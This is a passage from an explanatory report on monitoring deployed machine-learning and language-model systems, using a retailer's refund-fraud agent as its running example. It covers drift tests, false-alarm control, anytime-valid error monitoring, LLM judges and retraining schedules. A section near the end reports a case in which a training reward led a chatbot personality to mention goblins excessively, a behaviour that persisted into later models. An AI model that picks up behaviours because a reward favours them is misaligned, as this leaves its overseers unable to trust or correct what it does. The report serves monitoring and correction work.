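Every difference in the formula is zero, so the index is zero. But reviewers who check only the high band now find 60 frauds a day instead of 150. Even if only the 90 fraudulent claims had changed bands, the change would still go unnoticed, because the index would be about 0.0006, which is within the range expected by chance.

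A more sophisticated test of the inputs would not help if their overall distribution had stayed the same. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) ran PSI and other single-feature tests on artificial data in which only the relation between inputs and answers changed. The tests found nothing in four of the five types of data, and succeeded in the fifth only because of a quirk in how the data had been generated. Tests that examined all the columns together found the changes, but those columns included the true answers, which the retailer would not yet have. Replacing the true answers with the classifier's score would not help, because the classifier calculates that score from the same inputs.

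### Four other tests

#### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

This test compares a numerical feature without dividing it into bands. For every value z, the analyst finds the share of old claims at or below z, written F_old(z), and the same share for new claims. The result is the largest gap between them:

D = max |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|.

At the top of the low score band, the two shares are 50% and 40%, so D is at least 0.10. With 10,000 claims in each sample, D would exceed 0.019 only about 5% of the time if the distribution of scores had not changed.

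The test can detect changes of any kind in a single feature, including trivial ones. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50% to 50.5%. A gap that large would occur by chance only 0.15% of the time, so the test raises an alarm, even though few banks would consider the change important.

#### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole claims instead of single features. The analyst chooses a function that gives 1 for two identical claims and falls towards 0 as they become less similar, and then calculates

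MMD² = average similarity among old claims + average similarity among new claims − 2 × average similarity between old and new claims.

If the data have not changed, an old claim resembles a new one as much as it resembles another old one, so the result is close to zero.

Suppose half of all claims are large and half come from new accounts, with each of the four combinations making up 25%. Later, all the large claims come from new accounts and all the small ones from old accounts. Each feature is still split evenly, so its PSI is zero. But if the similarity between two claims is 1 when they have the same combination and 0 otherwise, MMD² = 0.25 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.25.

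To check whether chance could explain the result, a computer mixes the old and new claims, then repeatedly splits them at random and recalculates it. This takes a lot of computing, since 20,000 claims form about 200 million pairs.

#### A classifier that tells old from new

An analyst can also train a classifier to predict whether a claim is old or new, using half the claims for training and the rest for testing. On 10,000 test claims, half of them old, random guessing would be right 50% of the time, plus or minus about one percentage point. If the classifier reaches 55%, the data have changed. The analyst can then read the claims that it rates most likely to be new. If they all share the wording of a refund template from a forum, for example, the template explains the change.

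#### Control charts

A control chart tracks one figure over time. The simplest kind raises an alarm when a single day's value is too far from normal. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, instead adds up small deviations, so it can detect a slight but lasting change. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. A common version is

S_today = max(0, S_yesterday + x − 0.5),

where x is today's deviation from normal, measured in standard deviations (the usual size of the daily fluctuations). The alarm sounds when S exceeds 5.

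Suppose the share of claims from new accounts rises by one standard deviation, from 5.5% to about 5.7%, and stays there. CUSUM would take about 10 days on average to raise an alarm. A chart that raises an alarm only when a single day is three standard deviations above normal would take about 44 days. If the daily fluctuations follow a bell curve, either chart gives a false alarm less than once in two years. Real claims vary by weekday and season, so the retailer would have to subtract those patterns before using either chart.

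### False alarms

The retailer might test 50 features every day at the 5% level, so each test has a 5% chance of raising an alarm when nothing has changed. That gives an average of 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 false alarms a day, or about 900 a year. If the tests are independent, at least one would raise a false alarm on 92% of days, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms. If the features are related, the average is the same, but the false alarms tend to arrive in groups, which makes them look more convincing.

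The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% among the tests, so each one raises an alarm only at the 0.1% level. Days with a false alarm fall to about 5%, or roughly 18 a year, but changes must be larger before a test detects them. The retailer could also test fewer features, or act only when an alarm lasts for several days.

*What Changed?* (2026) warns that an ordinary significance test is invalid when repeated on every new block of data. It also compares detectors twice, once at their default settings and once after each is adjusted to give no false alarms on unchanged data. The second comparison is fairer, because a detector that constantly raises alarms will catch every real change.

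### How well the tests work

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), an early and influential study, compared how well different tests detected changes made to sets of photographs and images of handwritten digits. The best method applied the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to an image classifier's outputs instead of to the raw pixels. It detected 47% of the changes from 100 images, 70% from 1,000 and 79% from 10,000. A classifier trained to tell old images from new detected only 21% from 100 images, but 67% from 10,000. Removing images of one digit or object, a form of label shift, was hard to detect, and the best method did so only 7% of the time from 200 images.

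The tests also detected a difference between the standard training and test images of handwritten digits, which researchers had assumed were alike. The sixes slanted differently in the two sets, but this did not harm the classifier.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring census data in which nothing changed. With 50 records a day, PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 200 records it did so on fewer than two days, and with 350 or more hardly ever. Small samples cause false alarms partly because, with ten bands and 50 records, chance alone gives an average PSI of about 0.18 per feature, close to Singh's alarm threshold of 0.2.

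Singh's other results are less convincing. Singh reports that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the detailed tables show the same counts with and without it. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test also raised fewer false alarms than even a single test at the 5% level should.

Pullu and colleagues used 137.5 million rows of data from Trendyol, a large Turkish online retailer. They kept the real features unchanged and added artificial answers, then changed some of those answers. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test raised an alarm in every case, apparently because two columns held identification numbers that differed between the old and new samples for reasons unrelated to the drift. Testing the refund system's order numbers would cause the same problem, because they always rise.

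A faster, approximate version of MMD did best. When the researchers changed 5% to 10% of the answers, it flagged 80% of the affected stretches of data and only 3% of the others. When they changed less than 0.6%, it flagged none. Doubling the retailer's fraud rate would change about 2% of the answers, a level the researchers did not test. In Singh's experiment, MMD almost never detected a change, but only one of 14 features had shifted and Singh used the software's default settings. Before relying on a test, an organisation should therefore try it on its own data with deliberately introduced changes.

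### Changed customers or a broken pipeline?

Suppose the share of claims without a delivery record rises from 5% to 15%. The courier may be losing more parcels, in which case the retailer owes more refunds. Or the software that looks up the records may be failing, in which case many of those parcels arrived. All the tests above would give the same result in both cases, but the first might call for retraining the classifier and the second for repairing the software.

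Leest and colleagues show how much this distinction matters, using a model that predicts which customers will cancel a music subscription. They estimated the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, without current labels. A standard method that assumes the customers have changed had an error of 0.01 when they had, but 0.16 when a fault had wrongly set many customers' listening activity to zero. A method that assumes faulty data had an error of 0.41 when the customers had changed and 0.05 when the data were faulty.

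They solve this by recording how the software produces each feature, such as whether a lookup succeeded and how old the data were. They then take old data with known answers and introduce the same faults. If 10% of lookups fail today, they make 10% fail in the old data. Next, they give more weight to the old customers who most resemble today's, judging only by features that the fault has not affected. Finally, they run the model on these adjusted data and compare its predictions with the known answers.

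The researchers tested this method on 12 public datasets and on data about subscriptions, taxi trips and loans, with six kinds of simulated fault. On the 12 datasets, when values were missing, its estimates of the model's accuracy were off by 1.7 percentage points on average. The error was 2.5 points when they allowed only for changes in the population, 2.7 when they allowed only for the fault, and 3.4 when they assumed that nothing had changed. Allowing for both was usually best, though not for every dataset and measure.

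It can also show which fault to repair first. In one week of the subscription example, a failed lookup affected many customers but barely harmed the predictions, while a wrong payment code harmed them more. Two weeks later, the method missed a sharp decline in performance when the share of customers who cancelled nearly doubled.

In most of these experiments, the researchers told the method which faults were present. A real organisation would first have to find them, and might not have recorded the necessary details. Even so, the retailer could easily record with each claim whether the courier lookup succeeded. It could then answer the question about the missing delivery records within minutes.

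### What drifts in a language-model system

The refund agent depends on more than customers' claims, and several parts of its surroundings can change independently:

| What changes | Example | What the retailer could monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Topics | Customers start writing about a product recall | The meaning of incoming messages |
| Retrieved documents | The agent finds last year's returns policy beside the new one | Which documents the agent uses, and their dates |
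| Prompts | Staff add a rule after every mistake until the instructions are three times as long | The version and length of each prompt |
| Tools | The courier's tool starts to give times in another time zone | The format and range of the tool's answers |
| The supplier's model | The supplier updates the model under the same name | The agent's answers to fixed test claims |

Engineers usually test text for drift by turning each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They can then compare the old and new embeddings using MMD, or train a classifier to tell them apart. If they replace the software that produces the embeddings, the numbers change even if customers write as before, so they must convert the reference messages again with the new software. Panellists in InfoQ's *AI in Production* (2026) named drift in meaning and in embeddings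 among the problems of running AI agents.

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) lists longer prompts, changed inputs and unannounced supplier updates as causes of silent failure, which produces no error message. The paper estimates that organisations take from a day to several weeks to notice. It recommends tracking the length of the model's answers and their similarity to earlier ones.

### Changes in the supplier's model

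A retailer's software reaches a rented language model through a fixed address called an endpoint. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), suppliers change the model's weights, its safety rules and the computers that run it without changing the endpoint. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that this can happen even when the model's name includes a date and the supplier considers it the same model.

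Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a very cheap way to detect such changes. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and some suppliers reveal the highest of these probabilities. The researchers sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour, asked for one token in reply and recorded the probabilities. The probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so they compared each day's average with the previous day's and reported only jumps far outside the usual range.

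In just over four months, the method flagged 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten suppliers, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. The rate varied greatly between suppliers, and OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed none. In laboratory tests, the method was slightly better at detecting small changes than repeatedly asking a model 100 algebra questions. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for the questions.

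No supplier confirmed a specific change, although one said it makes changes regularly. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, returned the probabilities. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, or show whether the refund agent now makes worse decisions. The retailer could use it as a cheap hourly check and run a more expensive test whenever it raises an alarm.

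### Rerunning a fixed set of tests

The more expensive test is usually to rerun a fixed set of past cases with known answers, both on a schedule and after every update. *AI Assurance* (2026) gives the example of a travel assistant instructed to recommend non-stop flights first. After an unannounced update, it sometimes fails to do so, and nobody notices for weeks because nothing breaks. A daily test with a few flight searches could have revealed the problem. If an organisation changes both the model and the prompt, *AI Assurance* advises testing each change separately before testing them together.

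*RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of test cases in which two versions of a system choose different outcomes, such as paying or refusing a claim. Suppose the old and new versions of the retailer's agent each pay 1,200 of 2,000 test claims. If 40 claims went from paid to refused and another 40 went the other way, the share is 80 / 2,000 = 4%, even though the totals are the same. Somebody can read those 80 claims and judge which version was right. The measure can't detect a change in what the agent writes to the customer if the outcome stays the same.

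Because an agent's outputs vary from one run to the next, the retailer first needs to run the unchanged agent several times. If the old version's results differ between runs on 3% of the claims, a 4% difference between the old and new versions is weak evidence of a change.

A fixed test set can reveal changes in the system but not in the customers, because the test claims stay the same. It is therefore useful alongside drift tests on live claims. If the live claims change while the test results stay steady, the cause is probably the customers or the data feeds. If only the test results change, the cause is more likely the model, the prompt or a tool. The retailer can narrow this down by running the tests once with saved copies of the retrieved documents and once with the current ones.

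Over time, the test claims also become less like the real ones, and staff may adjust the agent's instructions until it passes those particular tests. *RADE* recommends adding cases that reflect new conditions while keeping the old set for comparison. For the refund system, the newest cases with confirmed answers would already be two months old.

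## How can it tell that the model has got worse before all the true answers arrive?

The retailer needs true answers as well as drift tests to find out whether the refund system now makes more mistakes. It can get a few before the 60 days are up by investigating some claims straight away, and several statistical methods can detect a rise in errors from a fairly small number of true answers.

### Harmful and harmless shift

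Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that an alarm should depend on whether a shift does harm, more than on whether it is covariate shift or label shift. Either kind can be harmless. In one of their simulated examples, the share of cases in one class falls from 70% to 30%, but a good model still classifies nearly all cases correctly because the two classes look so different.

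People can't easily tell by eye which changes to a model's inputs will do harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas altered images of handwritten digits and gave them to a classifier trained on clean ones. The alterations included blurring the digits, drawing a zigzag across them and moving them within the image. Only moving the digits, which looks trivial to a person, consistently pushed the error rate past their limit.

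The retailer also has to choose how to measure harm. Suppose the refund system decides 2% of claims wrongly. Since 2% of claims are fraudulent, a system that paid every claim would have the same error rate. Tracking wrongly paid and wrongly refused claims separately, or giving them different weights, would be better. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method works with any such measure, as long as the harm from one claim has a fixed maximum. The examples here use the plain error rate to keep the arithmetic short.

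### Why checking every day causes false alarms

Suppose the retailer gets some true answers each day and tests whether the error rate across all the answers received so far differs from the old one. If it runs this test at the 5% level after each of 50 equal daily batches, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 32%, and that chance approaches 100% if the testing continues indefinitely. This happens because the measured error rate varies by chance, and each test is another opportunity for it to differ enough from the old rate to trigger an alarm.

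The retailer could divide the 5% among the days, as the Bonferroni correction divides it among features, but monitoring has no last day, so the daily share would have to keep shrinking. Under one scheme that Podkopaev and Ramdas examine, the test on day 60 would use a level of about 0.0008%, and only a large change would trigger an alarm. The scheme is stricter than necessary because each day's test reuses most of the previous day's data, so there are far fewer separate chances of a false alarm than the correction allows for.

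An anytime-valid test keeps its limit on false alarms however often somebody checks it. One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who bets that the error rate is above 3%. The gambler starts with $1. Each time a true answer arrives, the gambler's money is multiplied by 1.97 if the system was wrong and by 0.97 if it was right. If the true error rate is exactly 3%, the average multiplier is

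0.03 × 1.97 + 0.97 × 0.97 = 1,

so the gambler neither gains nor loses on average. At any lower error rate, the gambler loses.

The retailer raises an alarm if the gambler ever has $20. If the error rate stays at or below 3%, the chance of a false alarm is at most one in 20. If the chance were higher, gamblers who stopped at $20 would end up with more on average than the $1 they started with, which is impossible in a game that is fair or worse. If the error rate is 6%, the gambler's money typically grows by about 1.2% per claim and reaches $20 after about 250 claims.

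Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, write the gambler's money after t claims as

M_t = (1 + λ₁(z₁ − ε)) × (1 + λ₂(z₂ − ε)) × … × (1 + λ_t(z_t − ε)),

where z is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, ε is the limit on the error rate, and λ is the size of the bet. (In the example, ε is 0.03 and λ is always 1.) The alarm sounds when M_t reaches 1/δ, where δ is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. The gambler may change the bet after every claim, but may use only past claims to choose it.

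The same idea gives a lower bound on the error rate. The retailer imagines one gambler for every possible limit and rules out each limit whose gambler has reached 1/δ. The lowest limit left is the bound, and it remains valid at every check.

### Supervised risk monitoring

Podkopaev and Ramdas's method compares the new error rate with the old one and allows for uncertainty in both. It raises an alarm when

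lower bound on new error > upper bound on old error + tolerance.

Suppose the refund system got 2% of 10,000 labelled claims wrong before release. A standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a margin that the true error rate has at most a 2.5% chance of exceeding:

√(ln(1/0.025) / (2 × 10,000)) ≈ 1.36 percentage points.

The upper bound on the old error is therefore 3.36%. If the retailer tolerates an increase of one percentage point, the alarm sounds when the lower bound on the new error passes 4.36%. A false alarm requires at least one of these bounds to be wrong. If the lower bound also has a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% for any kind of shift.

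Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable data possible, so its margin is too wide when errors are rare. An exact calculation for 200 errors in 10,000 claims gives an upper bound of about 2.3%, which lowers the alarm limit to 3.3%. If the error rate rose to 6% just as monitoring began, a gambler with well-chosen bets would need about 1,270 labelled claims to prove that the rate was above 4.36%, but only about 400 to prove that it was above 3.3%. Bounds that adapt to the variability of the data also detected harm sooner in Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations.

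Worse failures are quicker to detect. Detecting a rise in the error rate to 10% would take about 130 labelled claims, even with the limit at 4.36%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that, for a related method, the expected delay in detection shrinks as the increase in error grows.

The refund system handles 1,270 claims in about three hours, so nearly all the delay comes from the 60-day wait for labels. The method can't shorten that wait, although it can use labels that arrive late.

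The retailer could do that itself by having staff pick 100 claims at random each day and investigate them thoroughly, for example by asking the courier for its delivery photograph and calling the customer. It would then detect the rise to 6% in about 13 days with the Hoeffding margin, or 4 days with the exact one. If each investigation took as long as ten ordinary reviews, the checks would use a quarter of the reviewers' capacity. They would probably still miss some fraud that comes to light only later.

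#### When the model was good for a long time

When the data may keep changing, Podkopaev and Ramdas test the average error since monitoring began. Suppose the refund system's error rate is 2% for 300 days and then jumps to 6%. The average would take another 432 days to pass 4.36%.

One proposed remedy is to start a fresh test every day and raise an alarm when any of the tests does. The retailer has to accept occasional false alarms. If each test has a 1-in-365 chance of ever raising a false alarm, the average wait for one is at least a year.

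Timans and colleagues test the current error rate instead of the average. A long good period also delays detection here, because the gambler keeps losing money. After 1,000 claims at a 2% error rate, the gambler in the earlier example would have almost nothing left, and would then need about 1,600 claims, instead of 250, at a 6% error rate to reach $20. Timans and colleagues reduce this delay by betting nothing while the observed error rate is below the limit and by basing bets only on recent cases. Using fewer recent cases makes the test react faster but also makes it more sensitive to chance.

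Timans and colleagues tested the method on pictures from outside the model's training categories, on satellite images taken over several years, and on readings from a ship's turbine as it wore out. It detected excessive error sooner than the other methods that limited false alarms. Simply tracking the average error was faster still, but caused too many false alarms. The method needs the true answer after each decision, and they leave a version that works without true answers to future work.

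### Combining a few true answers with many guesses

Investigating 100 claims a day leaves 9,900 without a prompt answer. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a second model to guess the right answers for the rest. The investigated claims then show how far off the guesses are. In its simplest form, the estimate is

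error = guessed error on the other claims + (true error − guessed error) on the investigated claims.

Suppose the second model's guesses imply that the refund system got 5% of the 9,900 claims wrong. On the 100 investigated claims, the guesses imply an error rate of 4%, but the investigators find 3%. The guesses seem to be one percentage point too high, so the estimate is 5% + (3% − 4%) = 4%.

This estimate is right on average even if the guesses are bad, provided that staff choose the investigated claims at random. If they investigate only suspicious claims, they measure the second model's bias on a sample that doesn't represent all claims. Zhang and colleagues also multiply both guessed figures by a weight, which they adjust using past data. Setting the weight to zero removes the guesses from the estimate.

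They then use the same alarm rule as Podkopaev and Ramdas. The limit on false alarms holds no matter how poor the second model is, but a poor model can delay a real alarm. Because the method adds and subtracts guesses, the estimate for a single batch can fall below 0% or rise above 100%, and the bound has to allow for this wider range. The guesses help only if they reduce random variation enough to make up for the wider range.

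In the researchers' main language-model experiment, a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, answered questions from several benchmarks. From step 200, they mixed in questions that it could not answer correctly. Each step provided one true answer and 15 guesses. The average error passed the allowed level at step 280, and the method raised an alarm at about step 500. With true answers alone, the alarm came at step 530, so the guesses shortened the delay from 250 steps to about 220.

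When the researchers adjusted the weight, the alarm came sooner with a better second model, on average at step 509 with the weakest model they tried and at step 450 with GPT-4.1. In an experiment with increasingly noisy images, the average error passed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the method that used only true answers raised one at about step 800. A method that used no true answers raised no alarm.

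The gains are modest, and the default setting allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, five times the retailer's limit. A stricter setting would delay the alarm with or without the guesses. Getting 100 true answers promptly each day helps the retailer much more than adding guesses to them.

### Language models as judges

A language model could judge all 10,000 of the day's refund decisions within hours, which makes it tempting to skip the investigations and count the decisions it marks as wrong. Suppose the refund system is wrong on 2% of claims. The judge catches 80% of the wrong decisions, but it also marks 5% of the right ones as wrong. Its count would suggest an error rate of

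0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.5%,

and about three-quarters of the decisions it marked would in fact be right. If the true error rate doubled to 4%, the figure would rise only to 8%. It would rise to 8% as well if an update to the judge made it mark 6.5% of right decisions as wrong, with no change in the refund system at all.

Investigated claims can distinguish these two cases, but a judge this inaccurate adds little to them. By Zhang and colleagues' variance formula, combining 100 investigated claims with the judge's guesses gives an estimate about as precise as 122 investigated claims would give alone. If the judge marked only 0.5% of right decisions as wrong, the equivalent would be about 250. Both figures ignore the effect of the wider range. This error rate matters so much because right decisions are far more common than wrong ones.

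A judge may also share the refund agent's weaknesses. If both mistake generated photographs for real ones, the judge's count will not change, and the retailer will depend entirely on its investigators to discover the problem.

A judge that receives the same records as the agent also cannot determine whether a parcel really arrived, however capable it is. Zhang and colleagues' experiment was easier in this respect, because a more capable model could work out the answers to the benchmark questions. The retailer's judge can still check whether the agent paid a claim despite a delivery record, or refused one that the returns policy allows, so the retailer would do better to use it to find broken rules than to find fraud.

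### Telling changed customers from changed fraud

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) is designed to detect harm and diagnose its cause. Its main test measures how far each prediction is from the true answer and ranks that error among those from earlier cases. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so an imaginary gambler who bets on some ranks over others can't expect to make money. Large winnings are therefore evidence that something has changed.

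A second test checks only the inputs. When it detects a change, the main test starts giving more weight to the earlier cases that most resemble the new ones. If furniture claims became common, for example, the main test would compare them mainly with earlier furniture claims and would not raise an alarm merely because there were more of them.

If only the main test raises an alarm, Prinster and colleagues diagnose concept drift. If both tests raise one, the researchers conclude that the inputs have changed too much for the weighting to compensate. That conclusion could mislead the retailer at Christmas, when new customers and new kinds of fraud may arrive together. The second test needs no true answers, but the main test needs one for every case it uses.

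On three public datasets, about medical spending, bicycle hire and superconductors, Prinster and colleagues' main test needed 116 to 190 cases on average to detect concept drift, while Podkopaev and Ramdas's basic test needed 537 to 803. The difference was smaller when Podkopaev and Ramdas's version that starts a new test at each step was compared with Prinster and colleagues' equivalent. The equivalent needed 102 cases instead of 111 on medical spending and was no faster on bicycle hire. Prinster and colleagues later corrected a theorem that had left out a necessary assumption, but this did not affect the experiments.

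Podkopaev and Ramdas had criticised an earlier, unweighted form of this approach because it reacted similarly to slow harmful drift and slow harmless drift. The weighting prevents many unnecessary alarms about changed inputs. But the retailer still can't set how many extra mistakes it will tolerate, and the test could raise an alarm because predictions had improved.

### Disagreement between models

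*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes D3M, a method that needs no true answers once the model is in use. It trains a classifier whose last layer can generate many slightly different versions of the model, all plausible given the training data. The versions mostly agree on familiar cases but disagree more on unfamiliar ones, where the training data don't settle the answer.

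Before release, the researchers draw many samples of normal data. For each sample, they measure how often each version disagrees with the main model and record the highest rate. After release, they calculate the same figure for each new batch and raise an alarm if it is higher than, say, 90% of the recorded figures. A classifier trained mostly on claims for phone cases might trigger this alarm when furniture claims start arriving.

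The method assumes that the relation between inputs and right answers stays the same, so it can't detect pure concept drift. If fraudsters started to send convincing photographs, the versions would all still treat a photograph as a good sign and make the same mistake. The limit on false alarms applies to each check separately, so at the 10% level, a daily check would give about 36 false alarms a year even if nothing changed.

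Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on data on which they knew a model would perform worse. With batches of 50 cases, it detected the change 99% of the time for tissue slides from a new hospital, 74% for a new set of everyday photographs and 69% for heart-disease records. The heart-disease result is unreliable, because the detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs.

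They also used hospital records to predict which patients would die within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 barely got worse in later years, and the method raised few alarms. When they trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the test data, its accuracy fell and the method detected the drop. These results are encouraging for changes in who the patients are, but the method could still miss a change in treatment that altered the risk for otherwise similar patients.

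The table compares what each method needs and promises:

| Method | True answers needed in use | What the limit on false alarms covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised monitoring (Podkopaev and Ramdas) | A steady supply, which may be late | The whole monitoring period |
| True answers plus guesses (Zhang and colleagues) | At least one at every step | The whole monitoring period |
| Current error rate (Timans and colleagues) | One after every decision | The whole period, for each decision threshold separately |
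| Ranked prediction errors (Prinster and colleagues) | One for every case in the main test | The whole period, or the average time between false alarms |
| Model disagreement (Nguyen and colleagues) | None | Each check separately |

### The case for statistical monitoring in health care

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that medical AI needs monitoring methods whose error rates are known. They cite a review which found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Clinicians often check performance by hand and at irregular intervals, so a decline may harm patients before anybody detects it.

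Dolin and colleagues propose first testing whether the data have changed. If they have, a second test checks whether performance has fallen by more than a clinically meaningful amount. The hospital then looks for the patients most affected, collects more true answers about them and adjusts the model.

A test for decline won't detect a model that was bad from the start. Epic's sepsis model missed 67% of cases at Michigan Medicine, and if it had done so since its first day there, the test would have found no decline. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method also allows a fixed limit, which would solve this problem. If the hospital had decided that the model must not miss more than half of sepsis cases, a gambler with well-chosen bets would have needed about 50 cases to reach $20, a small fraction of those in the Michigan study.

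Besides the shortage of true answers, Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that tests on records with many features need large samples and may miss real changes. They also acknowledge that their test for covariate shift assumes the relation between inputs and answers is unchanged, which a hospital usually can't verify from the inputs alone. They leave out language models because they consider monitoring still unsolved even for simpler predictive models.

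Their order of testing is also questionable, because the proposed test for concept drift uses true answers, and a hospital that already has those could test the model's performance directly. A limit on false alarms is not enough to make a monitor useful, since a monitor that never raised an alarm would meet any such limit. A hospital should also ask how many patients the monitor would need to detect a given amount of harm.

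### Harm that the average hides

Dolin and colleagues warn that average performance can conceal a decline for particular groups of patients. The same could happen at the retailer. Suppose 5% of claims, or 500 a day, are written in Spanish, and an update to the agent raises the error rate on them from 2% to 12%. The overall error rate becomes

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 12% = 2.5%,

far below the alarm limit of 4.36%. Yet the refund system now gets 60 of these customers' claims wrong each day instead of 10.

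The retailer could monitor Spanish claims separately, but it has less data on them. If 500 of the original 10,000 labelled claims were in Spanish, the Hoeffding margin for this group is 6.1 points, and the alarm limit rises to 9.1%. The retailer would need about 770 labelled Spanish claims to prove that the error rate is above this limit. A random sample of 100 claims a day contains only about five in Spanish, so the investigations would take roughly 155 days, which is longer than the 60-day wait for the confirmed answers. If staff investigated 50 Spanish claims a day instead, they would need about 15 days, but the retailer would have to give those claims less weight when calculating the overall error rate.

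Monitoring many groups also creates more chances for a false alarm. With 20 groups, the retailer could keep the total chance of a false alarm at 5% by requiring each gambler to reach $400 instead of $20. Since a successful gambler's money grows exponentially, this only doubles the number of claims needed to reach the threshold.

The retailer can't set up a test for a group that nobody has thought of, and Dolin and colleagues describe finding the affected group as an open problem. Staff can at least read the wrong decisions that investigators find and look for something the cases have in common, such as a language, a product or a courier. They should then test any suspected group on new claims. The original claims would exaggerate the group's error rate, because staff picked it for its many errors in those claims.

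## When does feedback repair a system, and when does it make it worse?

When monitoring shows that the refund system is making more mistakes, staff collect reports and outcomes, find the cause, change the system, test the change and check in live use that the problem has gone. This corrective loop works well when the data show what the system got wrong. But the refund system's decisions affect which data the retailer sees, so the loop can also reinforce a mistake.

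### Following a fault to its source

Suppose 40 customers complain in a week that the agent asks for a photograph of a parcel that never arrived. A customer-service worker finds that the complaints began on the day somebody added a rule about damaged goods to the agent's instructions. An engineer limits the rule to damage claims, adds a few of the complaints to the fixed test set, reruns the tests and releases the new instructions. Two weeks later the complaints have stopped. That is good evidence that the change worked, but customers may have given up complaining, so the engineer should also read some recent non-delivery claims.

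A repair can come too late for the next version. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case that began in November 2025, when users found the new GPT-5.1 model oddly familiar in conversation. Staff checked its verbal habits and found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%. This didn't seem alarming, but mentions of goblins increased further with GPT-5.4. Two-thirds of these mentions came from "Nerdy", an optional personality that accounted for only 2.5% of responses. A reward that OpenAI used to train this personality had favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins in 76% of the datasets that staff checked.

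OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more often, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool to suppress them. The retailer could make a similar mistake if it repaired the courier's data feed but left a weekend of wrongly paid claims labelled as honest in the training data.

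### When to retrain

If customers or fraudsters have changed, the usual repair is to retrain the model on newer data. An organisation can do this on a schedule or when a trigger, such as a drift alarm, goes off.

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, treat the choice as a trade-off. They add up the cost of every retraining and the cost of every error, and look for the lowest total. Suppose each month of age raises the refund system's error rate by 0.1 percentage points. That means 10 more wrong decisions a day, or $12,000 a month at $40 each. If retraining costs c dollars and removes the extra errors, retraining every k months costs on average

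c / k + $6,000 × (k − 1)

per month. At $20,000 per retraining, the best interval is two months, for an average of $16,000 a month. At $100,000, including staff time and tests, it is four months, for an average of $43,000. A drift alarm that led to retraining every month would then cost $100,000 a month.

Drift detectors don't account for these costs. On Australian electricity data, Regol and colleagues found that one setting of ADWIN, a common detector, led to one retraining on average whether retraining was cheap or expensive. With perfect foresight, the best number of retrainings was 5.6 when retraining was cheap and zero when it was expensive. Their method, which forecasts the accuracy of present and future models, retrained 2.5 and 0.1 times, respectively. Across a range of retraining costs, it had the lowest total cost on six of seven datasets.

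Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, compared schedules and triggers in simulations that gave each policy a fixed number of retrainings and included the delay before a new model takes over. The table shows accuracy after the drift began, on artificial data, for models that stay unchanged between retrainings:

| Drift | Fixed schedule | Error rate above a limit | ADWIN alarm | No retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
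| Sudden | 70.3% | 61.8% | 61.4% | 48.9% |
| Gradual | 71.2% | 61.4% | 55.2% | 50.1% |
| Back and forth | 56.0% | 60.1% | 57.8% | 52.5% |

Retraining on a schedule clearly worked best under sudden and gradual drift. It did worse under back-and-forth drift, but that difference could be due to chance. The error limit triggered most of its retrainings in response to random fluctuations before the drift began, while ADWIN often missed gradual drift and used few of its allowed retrainings.

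The fixed allowance explains much of the error limit's poor result. A retailer that could pay for one more retraining after a false alarm would get better results from the error limit than these. But the simulation supplied the true answers immediately, and Dasari expects triggers to do worse when answers arrive late. In Dasari's test on a card-fraud dataset, fraud was so rare, and the errors therefore so erratic, that ADWIN used up its whole allowance on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial settings.

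When the model instead made a small update after every case, none of the policies was meaningfully better than never retraining. This result comes from a simple linear model with immediate answers. Frequent updates also leave less time to test each one.

The retailer could reasonably retrain every two months, and also whenever a large rise in errors is confirmed. It should also check that training and release take less time than the interval between retrainings. In Dasari's simulations, a new retraining could not start until the last one had finished, so with a delay of 520 steps and an interval of 500, every other retraining was skipped.

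### Trying the change on live claims

The retailer can test a new version of the agent in a shadow run, where both versions receive every live claim but only the old version's decisions take effect. If the two disagree on 2% of claims, staff have 200 cases a day to read, which would occupy two or three reviewers.

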